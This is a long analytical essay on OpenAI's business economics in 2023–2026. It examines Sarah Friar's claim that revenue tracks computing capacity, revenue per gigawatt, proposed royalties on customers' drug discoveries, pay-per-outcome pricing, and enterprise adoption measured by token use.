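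"Tracks" describes a correlation, and her figures show that revenue and capacity rose together. They don't show whether more machines would have brought in more revenue. Suppose a bakery triples both its ovens and its sales every year. Another oven would have increased sales if customers were leaving empty-handed, but it would have gone unused if the owner bought each oven only after sales had risen. The bakery's yearly totals could look the same in both cases.

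By the end of 2025 OpenAI had contracted for several times the computing capacity it was using. If added capacity brings in customers, their spending will help pay for those contracts. But revenue and capacity may merely have grown at the same time, in which case OpenAI will have to find the customers some other way.

### Revenue per gigawatt

Dividing Friar's annualized revenue by her capacity figures gives $10 billion per gigawatt in both 2023 and 2024, and about $10.5 billion in 2025. A gigawatt drawn for all 8,760 hours of a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so OpenAI was earning $1.14 to $1.20 for each kilowatt-hour its machines could use. The machines probably used less, because they don't run at peak power all the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the gigawatts most likely cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

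A gigawatt of 2025 machines did much more work than a gigawatt of 2023 machines, so the steady ratio of revenue to gigawatts does not imply a steady price for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's gigawatts into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. On this measure, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while its capacity in gigawatts grew 9.5-fold.

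| End of year | Revenue per GW | Revenue per kWh of capacity | Computing power in H100 equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 billion | $1.14 | 103,000 | $2.22 |
| 2024 | $10 billion | $1.14 | 386,000 | $1.77 |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | $1.20 | 1.74 million | $1.31 |

Revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40 percent. The chip counts are estimates, and the 2025 count could be as low as 1.25 million, but even at that count OpenAI would have earned only $1.83 per chip per hour.

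Prices per token fell too. GPT-4 cost developers $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and by January 2026 Friar was measuring the cost of serving some models in cents. Newer hardware made this possible. Nvidia's Rubin chip can run some workloads at a tenth of its predecessor's cost per token, according to SiliconANGLE. If a gigawatt produces ten times as many tokens and each sells for a tenth of the old price, revenue per gigawatt stays the same. Over the three years Friar covered, the extra output and the lower prices roughly cancelled out, but they may not continue to.

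Revenue per gigawatt also looks steady partly because the figures are rounded. Other published run rates for the same three years were $1.6 billion, $5.5 billion and $21.4 billion. Using those, revenue per gigawatt rises from $8 billion to $9.2 billion and then $11.3 billion, an increase of about 40 percent. The capacity figure of "0.2 GW" could also stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

### Machines that serve no customer

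Friar's totals include the machines OpenAI uses for research and training, which generate no revenue directly. The rest run finished models for users, which is called inference.

Epoch AI worked out how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024 from documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and, by Epoch AI's estimate, $2 billion on research. Inference was therefore about 26 percent of the total, and Epoch AI estimated that it had risen to roughly half by 2025. Most of the 2024 research and training budget went on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produce the models OpenAI releases.

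These shares allow a closer test of Friar's claim about the "ability to serve customers". If capacity was split in the same proportions as spending, OpenAI had about 0.16 GW serving customers in 2024 and 0.95 GW in 2025. By this estimate, serving capacity grew about sixfold while annualized revenue slightly more than tripled, so revenue per gigawatt of serving capacity fell from about $38 billion to $21 billion.

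The estimate is rough because it applies a full year's spending to capacity at the end of December. A separate comparison in dollars shows a change in the same direction. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, or $2.06 for each dollar it spent on inference. From August to December 2025, according to Epoch AI, it took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, or $1.50 for each dollar.

So revenue grew about as fast as total capacity, but more slowly than the capacity that serves customers. Friar could argue that the extra serving capacity went to free users, or to models that reason for longer before answering, and that both will bring in sales later. She may be right, but revenue in a given year would still depend on much more than the number of machines available to answer questions.

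Computers used for research can also raise revenue by producing better models, but only after a delay. OpenAI had to run experiments and train GPT-5 before anyone could pay to use it.

### Four explanations for the parallel growth

Three yearly figures can't show how long such a delay is, or even whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute, because any two quantities that triple every year have a steady ratio at any lag. If compute takes a year to bring in revenue, we should divide each year's revenue by the previous year's capacity. The result is also fairly steady, at $30 billion per gigawatt for 2024 and $33 billion for 2025. If revenue instead pays for the next year's compute, we should divide each year's capacity by the previous year's revenue, which gives 0.30 GW and 0.32 GW per billion dollars.

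Revenue that triples will also match the growth of unrelated things that triple. The world's total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's revenue growth that year was closer to this global increase than to the growth in its own computing power, which more than quadrupled in H100 equivalents.

At least four explanations fit Friar's figures, and each would leave different traces:

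| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Compute limits sales | Customers wait or hit usage caps; new machines fill up quickly; sales jump after a data center opens |
| Sales pay for compute | Sales rise first, then orders for machines |
| Better models raise both | Sales jump when a model comes out, with little change in capacity |
| Contracts follow forecasts | Machines arrive on schedule even if customers don't, and some stand idle when the forecast is too high |

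Friar's post contains all four. The first three are parts of her flywheel, and the fourth follows because commitments made years in advance have to be based on forecasts. SiliconANGLE took her remark about committing money in stages to mean that OpenAI ties its data center investments to growth milestones. If so, demand comes before compute. She also conceded that capacity sometimes exceeds use, and at those times a shortage of machines can't be what limits sales.

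She was no more specific about the order on LinkedIn, where she described a model in which "revenue, reinvestment and capability advance together", according to Business Chief's *Open AI CFO*.

### What the evidence supports

The best evidence that compute limited sales is OpenAI's rationing in 2023, especially its decision to close Plus sign-ups that November. More capacity would almost certainly have brought in more subscribers in those weeks. The effect on total revenue is harder to find, because OpenAI's run rate rose by $0.3 billion from August to October 2023 and by the same amount from October to December, even though sign-ups were closed for part of the second period. Revenue from existing customers and the API may have made up for the subscribers OpenAI turned away.

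The market for chips also shows that AI companies wanted more capacity than they could easily get in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent by May. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data center and part of another, compared with the roughly $6.8 billion it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. A company would be unlikely to pay that much unless it expected to make good use of the machines.

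But Anthropic's sales were already growing rapidly before those machines arrived. Its run rate went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its capacity can't have more than tripled in three months. In April, Anthropic (2026) described a deal with Google and Broadcom as building the capacity to serve growth it had already seen among its customers. The orders for machines followed the sales, probably because the company was running out of capacity. Compute seems to have limited how much revenue Anthropic could earn, but a company can grow a lot before it reaches that limit.

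The longer trends also show only a loose connection between compute and revenue. Epoch AI fitted growth rates of 3.4 times a year to OpenAI's annualized revenue and 10 times a year to Anthropic's, but its *Leading AI companies* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year.

OpenAI's sales alone could not have paid for its compute. It spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, more than its revenue in each year, and investors covered the difference. Sales still helped indirectly, since investors and suppliers are more willing to finance a company whose revenue is tripling.

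Some of the clearest short-term changes in revenue coincide with the release of new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which reviewers liked, on September 3, 2026. In *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, the data firm TickerTrends (2026) estimated that OpenAI's run rate rose 13.4 percent in the four weeks to September 24, but only 1.9 percent from October 2 to November 25. These estimates deserve little weight by themselves, because TickerTrends doesn't explain its method and its figures rise by almost $5 billion in the eight days between the two periods.

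Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, though nobody has suggested that it had fewer machines that quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) linked the slowdown mainly to how good its models were compared with its competitors', and noted that users had disliked several recent versions of Claude. He also mentioned claims that AI use dips in the summer.

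If a company orders computing capacity to match forecast revenue growth, and the forecast proves roughly right, revenue and capacity will rise together even if capacity has no effect on sales. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was only about an eighth higher than it had forecast the year before. OpenAI was still planning the two together in July 2026, when the presentation that Stan described included revenue forecasts to 2030 alongside the computing budget.

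When a forecast is wrong, computing capacity and revenue should stop rising together, and this may have begun in autumn 2026. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below its plan. Forlini reported that a poor reception for GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame, and insiders cited by Landymore said customers had not increased their spending. Neither account mentions a shortage of computing capacity.

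*The Question Hiding Underneath ChatGPT's Scale*, by studioalpha, cites a Reuters report that Friar had raised concerns inside OpenAI about future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. She and Altman responded that they agreed on buying as much compute as possible. If the report is accurate, Friar did not expect new capacity to bring in enough revenue automatically.

The opening of a large data center should be the most direct test of whether capacity drives revenue. Oracle began delivering machines to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the site was running at 0.6 GW by the spring of 2026, equal to OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2024. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Abilene should have added about $6 billion to annualized revenue. OpenAI's run rate did rise by more than $11 billion between June and December 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI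 was adding capacity elsewhere during the same months. Separating these effects would require monthly figures for capacity, how much of it was in use and sales by product, none of which OpenAI has published.

On this evidence, Friar is very likely right that more computing capacity would have increased revenue in particular periods, above all in 2023, when OpenAI was turning away people who wanted to pay. The argument is much less convincing as a general rule that adding capacity will always increase revenue.

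### Revenue per gigawatt in 2026

OpenAI has not published a total for the capacity it was running in 2026, and its announcements mostly describe capacity it had arranged for later. In April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. "Securing" capacity means signing for it, and most of the sites were still under construction.

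The same month, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In it, OpenAI set a target of 30 GW by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW a year later. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI presented Anthropic as short of compute only weeks after Anthropic had tripled its run rate in a quarter.

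The best available figures for capacity in operation are outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. The table uses both forecasts for Anthropic. For Anthropic's 2026 revenue, it multiplies the $16.8 billion the company reported for the third quarter by four.

| Company and date | Annualized revenue | Capacity | Revenue per GW |
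|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1.9 GW | $10.5 billion |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) | $6.4 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts for year-end) | $8.3–10 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts for year-end) | $11–13 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 3–4 GW (OpenAI's forecast for year-end) | $17–22 billion |

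OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt probably stayed near the old figure or fell a little. Anthropic's roughly doubled using the outside forecasts, and about tripled using OpenAI's forecasts. Both companies' actual figures for 2026 are probably somewhat higher, because the table divides earlier revenue by capacity they weren't due to have until the end of December.

OpenAI's 1.4 GW estimate for Anthropic should be treated with some caution because OpenAI was trying to show investors that its rival was small. Other evidence suggests Anthropic had even less. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, and 42 percent of OpenAI's capacity would be 0.8 GW. At that capacity, Anthropic would have earned about $11 billion per gigawatt, much like OpenAI. But one Amazon campus in Indiana probably supplied Anthropic with more than 0.6 GW, and Epoch AI's range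 for its total is 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The cloud bill may have been low for that capacity because Anthropic paid less for its chips or added much of the capacity late in the year.

Anthropic's gross reporting distorts this comparison less than it distorts a comparison of revenue alone, because Anthropic also pays for the machines that run the Claude models cloud companies sell. OpenAI's gigawatt figure probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, just as OpenAI's run rate leaves out Microsoft's sales of those models.

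The difference is more likely due to the companies' customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay more when they use more, while OpenAI also has to run ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Anthropic depends on compute too, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described access to it as essential to the company's success, but Anthropic has earned more than OpenAI from each added gigawatt.

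Based on the outside forecasts, if OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate from 1.9 GW to 5 or 6 GW over the year, it increased by roughly a fifth between the end of September and the end of November. Revenue hardly moved in those two months.

### Friar's essay of July 31

Friar returned to the subject on July 31, 2026, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*. Her emphasis shifted from how much compute OpenAI had, which she had stressed in January, to what customers got from it and how much work each unit of compute could do.

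She argued that customers want a contract reviewed or a piece of software finished, not tokens for their own sake, so the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", including retries, errors and the time people spend supervising. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, a stronger one costs $0.50 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and checking each attempt takes $2 worth of an employee's time. If the customer keeps trying until the job is right, each success costs $5.25 on average with the cheap model and $2.78 with the stronger one. If checking costs nothing, the averages are $0.25 with the cheap model and $0.56 with the stronger one.

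Most of Friar's figures concern price and efficiency:

- OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.
- It had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, to $2 and $12.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, had helped engineers improve the software that runs OpenAI's models, which lowered serving costs by 20 percent.
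- Sol had also helped improve speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick draft of the next tokens saves the main model work. Tokens became more than 15 percent more efficient to generate.
- Better handling of context and earlier reasoning raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning tasks, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the model.

These figures make gigawatts of computing capacity a less reliable guide to revenue than they seemed in January. A 20 percent cut in serving costs lets OpenAI do 25 percent more work for the same spending, but an 80 percent price cut means it has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. If the 20 percent saving were the only improvement, OpenAI would need four times as much computing to sell those tokens, and Luna's revenue per gigawatt would fall by three-quarters. OpenAI may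 have made other savings earlier or accepted a lower margin.

The price cut is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of compute was holding back sales that summer. A company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to charge them 80 percent less. But OpenAI may have had spare machines for smaller models like Luna, or competitors may have forced it to cut the price, while it was still short of capacity for its strongest models.

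Friar did not withdraw the January argument and described much the same cycle again, but she no longer claimed that revenue tracks compute. She wrote that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure". OpenAI aimed to add capacity "against credible demand", judged by users, business commitments, API use, revenue and how fully it was using its existing machines. She put demand before compute more plainly here than she had in the January post.

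She also asked how quickly new capacity becomes productive and what customer demand it supports. The answers would help test her January claim, and OpenAI has the data to provide them, but the essay gives no figures for total capacity, how much of it is used, or revenue.

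## 2026: the proposal to share in customers' discoveries

OpenAI needs more ways to pay for its computing capacity, and in a post on January 18, 2026, Friar suggested that it might one day earn money from what its customers discover. She gave the idea one sentence: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." IP is intellectual property, such as patents. She added that the internet had evolved in the same way, which is partly true. App stores take a share of sales, and advertisers pay search engines for clicks. But internet providers don't own part of what people invent while using their service.

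Friar gave an example in the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), released the next day. OpenAI would license its technology to a drug company, and if the company found a successful drug, "we get a license portion of all its sales". She thought this would align OpenAI's interests with the customer's. She described it as a longer-term idea, after subscriptions, credits, shopping and ads. OpenAI was widening its choice of chips, products and business models, she said, so that it could keep paying for compute.

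At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", The Information reported. This may differ from what she described on the podcast, where OpenAI was licensing out its technology, because a license to a drug would normally give OpenAI rights in the drug itself. But The Information took her to mean a share of the profits, and she may have had the same arrangement in mind both times.

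### The reaction and OpenAI's clarification

The Information's headline was "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries". "Plans" overstated Friar's spoken remarks, which were about a possibility, but she did write "will" in her post.

Many people thought OpenAI was about to claim part of their work. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, jpster started a thread titled *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*. One user there worried about claims on drug molecules, alloys, chip designs and startups' products, and predicted that companies in fields that depend on patents would stop using the models. Others asked how OpenAI could enforce such a claim, or whether they would get a share for having supplied its training data. One user replied that OpenAI meant joint ventures, which both sides would have to agree to.

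Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science team, gave much the same answer on X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he wrote that Friar had been referring to large organizations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. He said OpenAI was open to such deals but was not making any, and that a future one would be a custom agreement with a company, "not something that would impact individual users". City AM's *OpenAI's real IP play* blamed "frothy headlines" for the panic but also noted that OpenAI needed to make a lot of money fast.

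Altman went further than Friar at a Cisco conference on February 3. He said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" from its discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships. Some research would need so much capital, he said, that "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some of those cases". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reported that he meant work too expensive for customers to fund alone.

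Friar had not said whether the drug company would also pay for its AI use. In Altman's version, the drug company would not, so OpenAI would provide computing time now and might wait a decade for any return. That would be awkward for a company that was relying on investors to cover its losses.

### Who owns the result

Friar's sentence covers three kinds of deal, which differ in how much OpenAI risks and in who owns what the AI helps to make.

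| Arrangement | Who owns the result | What OpenAI risks | When OpenAI gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| License with royalties | the customer | no royalty if the product fails, and the computing cost if OpenAI covers it | once the product is on sale |
| Share of intellectual property | the customer and OpenAI | the same, plus part of the cost of patenting and defending the invention | when the owners sell, license or use the invention |
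| Fee per completed task | the customer | the cost of failed attempts | soon after the task |

Under OpenAI's standard services agreement for businesses, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers to them any rights it might have had. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give individual users the same ownership, with the warning that other people may receive similar output. The ownership clause was still in the business terms on August 19, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to such documents.

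Under OpenAI's standard terms, a chemist who asks ChatGPT for a list of molecules owns the list, at least as far as OpenAI is concerned. To patent the molecules, she would still have to meet the patent office's requirements. OpenAI could claim a share of the intellectual property only under a separate contract that overrode the standard terms. A royalty wouldn't require a change in ownership, since a company can own a drug outright and still owe a percentage of its sales, but the company would have to agree to pay it.

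### What a royalty might be worth

In an invented example, OpenAI signs a deal for a 2 percent royalty on a drug that may sell $1 billion a year for ten years. The first payment would arrive ten years from now, and the drug has a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

If it succeeds, OpenAI receives $20 million a year for ten years, or $200 million in all. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because OpenAI can't invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the first $20 million is worth $7.7 million today and the last, 19 years from now, only $3.3 million. The ten payments together are worth about $52 million today. With a 10 percent chance of receiving them, the deal is worth about $5.2 million.

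Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales of $100 million or $10 billion | $0.5 million | $52 million |
| Royalty of 1 or 4 percent | $2.6 million | $10.4 million |
| Chance of success of 5 or 20 percent | $2.6 million | $10.4 million |
| First payment in 15 or 5 years | $3.2 million | $8.4 million |
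| Discount rate of 15 or 5 percent | $2.9 million | $10 million |

Sales matter most because they vary widely between drugs. Many approved drugs never reach $1 billion a year, while a few, such as the leading obesity and diabetes medicines, sell more than $10 billion. OpenAI would have to agree on a royalty long before anyone knew how well the drug it had helped to find would sell.

The example probably overvalues the royalty for a deal signed at the start of research. OpenAI puts the average time from finding a drug target to American approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. Fewer than a tenth of the candidates that enter human trials reach the market, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026), and many projects never produce a candidate good enough to test in people. With a 5 percent chance of success and a 15-year wait, the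 royalty is worth $1.6 million.

Signing many deals would make the income steadier. With deals on 20 unrelated drugs, each with a 10 percent chance of success, OpenAI would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. But it would need about 2,500 deals like the one in the example for their combined value today to equal the revenue it recognized in 2025.

The example also gives a limit on how much free computing OpenAI should offer under Altman's plan. Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). At the output price, $5.2 million buys about 208 billion tokens. If the customer would otherwise have paid for more than that, OpenAI would do better to charge for the computing. If the customer couldn't have paid at all, OpenAI need only consider its own computing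 cost, which is presumably lower than the list price.

### Would drug companies agree?

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, argued that discovering drug candidates is not the bottleneck in medicine. He wrote that candidates designed with AI do better than others in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, and that trials keep getting more expensive. He compared the proposal to giving Stephen King free copies of Microsoft Word in exchange for royalties on his next book. The comparison is a little unfair, since an AI model can suggest molecules but Word doesn't suggest plots. Still, if the expensive and uncertain part of drug development comes after discovery, a drug company has good reason to offer OpenAI only a very small share.

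It would also be hard to prove how much the model had contributed. Suppose a chemist uses an OpenAI model to summarize research on a protein, designs molecules with another company's software, and then changes the best one by hand. If the drug sells, OpenAI and the other software company could each claim to have made it possible. A contract could avoid this dispute by putting a royalty on every drug from a named research program. The customer would then owe money even if the AI had hardly helped, so it would probably insist on a lower rate.

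One of the Hacker News users claimed to know of talks with drug companies in which technology companies had insisted on a share of revenue from discoveries. "Nothing has ever killed discussions so quickly," the user wrote. The comment is anonymous, but the drug companies' reluctance makes sense, because a large drugmaker can easily afford to pay for tokens, and doing so avoids a claim on its sales 15 years later.

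A company that is confident in its drug will prefer to pay for tokens and keep all the revenue, while one with doubts will prefer to agree to a royalty it may never have to pay. OpenAI will therefore tend to end up with royalties on the weaker drugs unless it can judge drug projects about as well as their owners can.

Customers can also go to a supplier that asks for no share. They can do so without leaving OpenAI, which sells Rosalind by the token. jpster quoted a passage from The Information reporting that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, had also talked to young biotech companies about data licensing or partnerships. Some rivals may therefore want a share too, but a customer needs only one good supplier that doesn't.

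Altman's proposal makes more sense for a small biotech company with a promising idea and little cash. If OpenAI covers the company's AI costs, the company can spend its money on laboratory work, and it owes nothing if the drug fails. Giving up 2 percent of sales may cost it less than selling shares to cover those costs.

The proposal also has precedents, mostly from companies that specialize in AI drug discovery. AstraZeneca and the AI company insitro have a $1.5 billion partnership, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*. Some customers have expanded their partnerships, as Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Schrödinger and BMS expand partnership to deploy AI for drug discovery* reported in August 2026. Most of the headline sum usually depends on a drug passing later stages of development. When Roche and its subsidiary Genentech signed with the AI company Recursion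 in 2021, for example, they paid $150 million up front out of a possible $12 billion, or a little over 1 percent.

These deals show that drugmakers will share future income with an AI company, but not yet that the AI company earns much from it. The Information noted, in the passage jpster quoted, that few if any drugs had succeeded and earned firms like Recursion a large payment. Recursion also runs its own laboratory experiments, so it brings more to a partnership than a general-purpose model does.

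Some drugmakers now simply buy the tools. According to the podcast Latent Space, companies announced four big deals of this kind at an industry conference in January 2026, and Chai Discovery, a two-year-old startup that OpenAI has backed, was central to them. Investing in companies like Chai also lets OpenAI share in discoveries without negotiating a royalty on each drug.

### The Novo Nordisk partnership

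OpenAI's first big chance to try the idea after Altman's remark was a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, announced on April 14, 2026. Novo Nordisk planned to use OpenAI's models to analyze data, find promising drug candidates, and help with manufacturing, distribution and office work (Novo Nordisk, 2026). OpenAI would help train the company's roughly 68,800 employees. Pilot projects would come first, with full integration by the end of the year.

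According to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026), Novo Nordisk did not disclose the financial terms, and its announcement does not mention royalties or patents. A royalty on new drugs would be an odd way to pay for staff training and supply-chain software, so at least part of the deal is probably on ordinary terms. Drug discovery could have separate, unpublished terms.

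By June Novo Nordisk was also using Rosalind, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the company signed with Anthropic too in September, again without giving financial details, and would first test Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, on selected research and development work. If Novo Nordisk finds a drug after using both companies' models, it will be very hard to say which of them deserves a share.

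No royalty or patent-sharing deal between OpenAI and a drug company had become public by early December 2026. Friar described the business model again on September 8 in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). She listed advertising, subscriptions and charges based on use, and did not mention licensing or royalties. In October, OpenAI moved further into drug development by buying Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate the long process between a discovery and an approved treatment, which Albergotti considered the real bottleneck.

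### Payment per completed task

Outcome-based pricing is the only part of Friar's sentence that OpenAI is known to have tried, though in customer service rather than science. On August 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had in recent months begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, OpenAI has not announced the option, and the customers, prices and terms are unknown.

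Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and co-founded the AI agent company Sierra, supported the idea. In March, he had called outcome-based pricing the future of software business models in Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents* (2026).

Under this kind of pricing, the seller pays for the failures. Suppose OpenAI spends $0.30 on each support conversation and charges $1 for each one it resolves. It spends $30 on 100 conversations, so it makes $30 if it resolves 60 of them but loses $10 if it resolves only 20. With token pricing, the customer would have paid for all 100 conversations, whether or not they were resolved.

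Other companies' prices give an idea of what OpenAI might charge. TNW reports that Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its support agent resolves, and Zendesk roughly $1.20 to $1.50. Salesforce started at $2 per conversation, resolved or not, and later added a charge of about 10 cents per action, which is a usage fee because customers also pay for actions that fail.

Even in customer support, success can be hard to define. Intercom counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't ask for more help after the AI's last answer, according to Stripe, the payments company that handles the billing. A request could therefore be counted as resolved when the customer simply gave up. Zendesk uses an AI model to check each case within 72 hours.

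Bain's *AI Pricing* points out that some "outcome-based" prices depend on finished work, such as a resolved support request, rather than on business results, such as a customer staying for another year. Salesforce has negotiated some contracts based on how much its AI raises revenue or cuts costs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*. Such contracts raise the same problem as drug royalties, on a smaller scale. Stripe has warned that a rise in sales may come from marketing or the season, and that the two sides could argue over who caused it unless the contract sets clear rules.

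In a May survey by the research firm Futurum Group, which TNW cited, only 27 percent of buyers preferred to pay by outcome, while 43 percent preferred to pay by consumption. For OpenAI, though, a fee per task has an advantage over a share in a discovery, because the customer pays within weeks and the money can help pay that year's computing bills.

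## 2026: practical adoption in health, science and business

OpenAI can charge for results only if customers get results from its models. In her January post, Friar made getting customers those results the company's focus for 2026. She called this "practical adoption" and saw the best opportunities in health, science and business. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses had roughly tripled. There is far less evidence of what those businesses gained, and even less evidence of gains in health and science.

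### The capability overhang

Friar's goal builds on what OpenAI calls the capability overhang. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day as her post, defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. If a model could reconcile a company's accounts but the staff only use it to polish emails, the company has a large overhang and can get more from AI without waiting for a better model. A better model makes the overhang larger at first, because nobody has yet learned to use it.

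OpenAI illustrated the gap with data from ChatGPT, where a typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user. Friar repeated the figure in a LinkedIn post about that month's Davos meeting, as Estrada (2026) reported on January 27 in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. She wrote that the finance chiefs she met there were convinced AI was coming but wanted a return on investment, clean data and simpler systems before they deployed it. Estrada also described OpenAI research covering more than 70 countries. Some countries used ChatGPT's advanced features three times as much per person as others, and income alone did not explain the difference. People in Pakistan and Vietnam used its agent tools more than twice as often as average.

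The idea that customers get little from AI because they use it too lightly suits OpenAI, which sells usage. But customers may also get little because the models make mistakes that take a long time to check for, or because the remaining tasks aren't worth much. In those cases, heavier use would raise their bills more than their profits.

Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that ChatGPT should be the app that delivers the most value, not necessarily the one where people spend the most time.

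### How OpenAI measures the gap

OpenAI measures the overhang, the gap between what its models could be worth to a customer and what the customer actually gets from them, indirectly by comparing heavy users with ordinary ones. Each month it ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens generated per active user. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June.

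On this measure, the gap that Friar wanted to close more than tripled in five months. Typical firms' token use rose between 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold over the year, depending on the industry, but frontier firms' use grew much faster.

Much of the difference probably comes from agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64 percent of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. An employee who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may get an answer of a few hundred tokens. An agent that opens the file, tries several fixes and checks them may generate tens of thousands. If both spreadsheets end up correct, the company has gained about the same, but by token count the employee who used the agent seems to be using AI far more deeply.

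OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an "imperfect measure of business value", because a short response can be very useful and a long one useless. Token use can also fall when a model improves. The engineering changes that Friar praised in July let GPT-5.6 Sol perform better with far fewer tokens, so a customer who benefited from them could drop out of the frontier group.

On August 14, two days after OpenAI publicized the 8.3-fold gap, Friar told shareholders that enterprise customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing" to "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. They had stopped letting employees run up AI bills without showing results.

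OpenAI's earlier ratios used other measures, so they can't be combined with this one to show a trend. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that frontier firms sent twice as many messages per seat as the median company. It later estimated that frontier firms used 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker, and that the number of messages explained only 36 percent of the gap.

### Health

Friar wrote in January that people were already asking ChatGPT about their symptoms and using it to prepare for doctor's visits. That month OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. If a user asks about a new drug, the answer could then take her other prescriptions into account. Estrada reported that OpenAI said it would not train its models on personal medical data.

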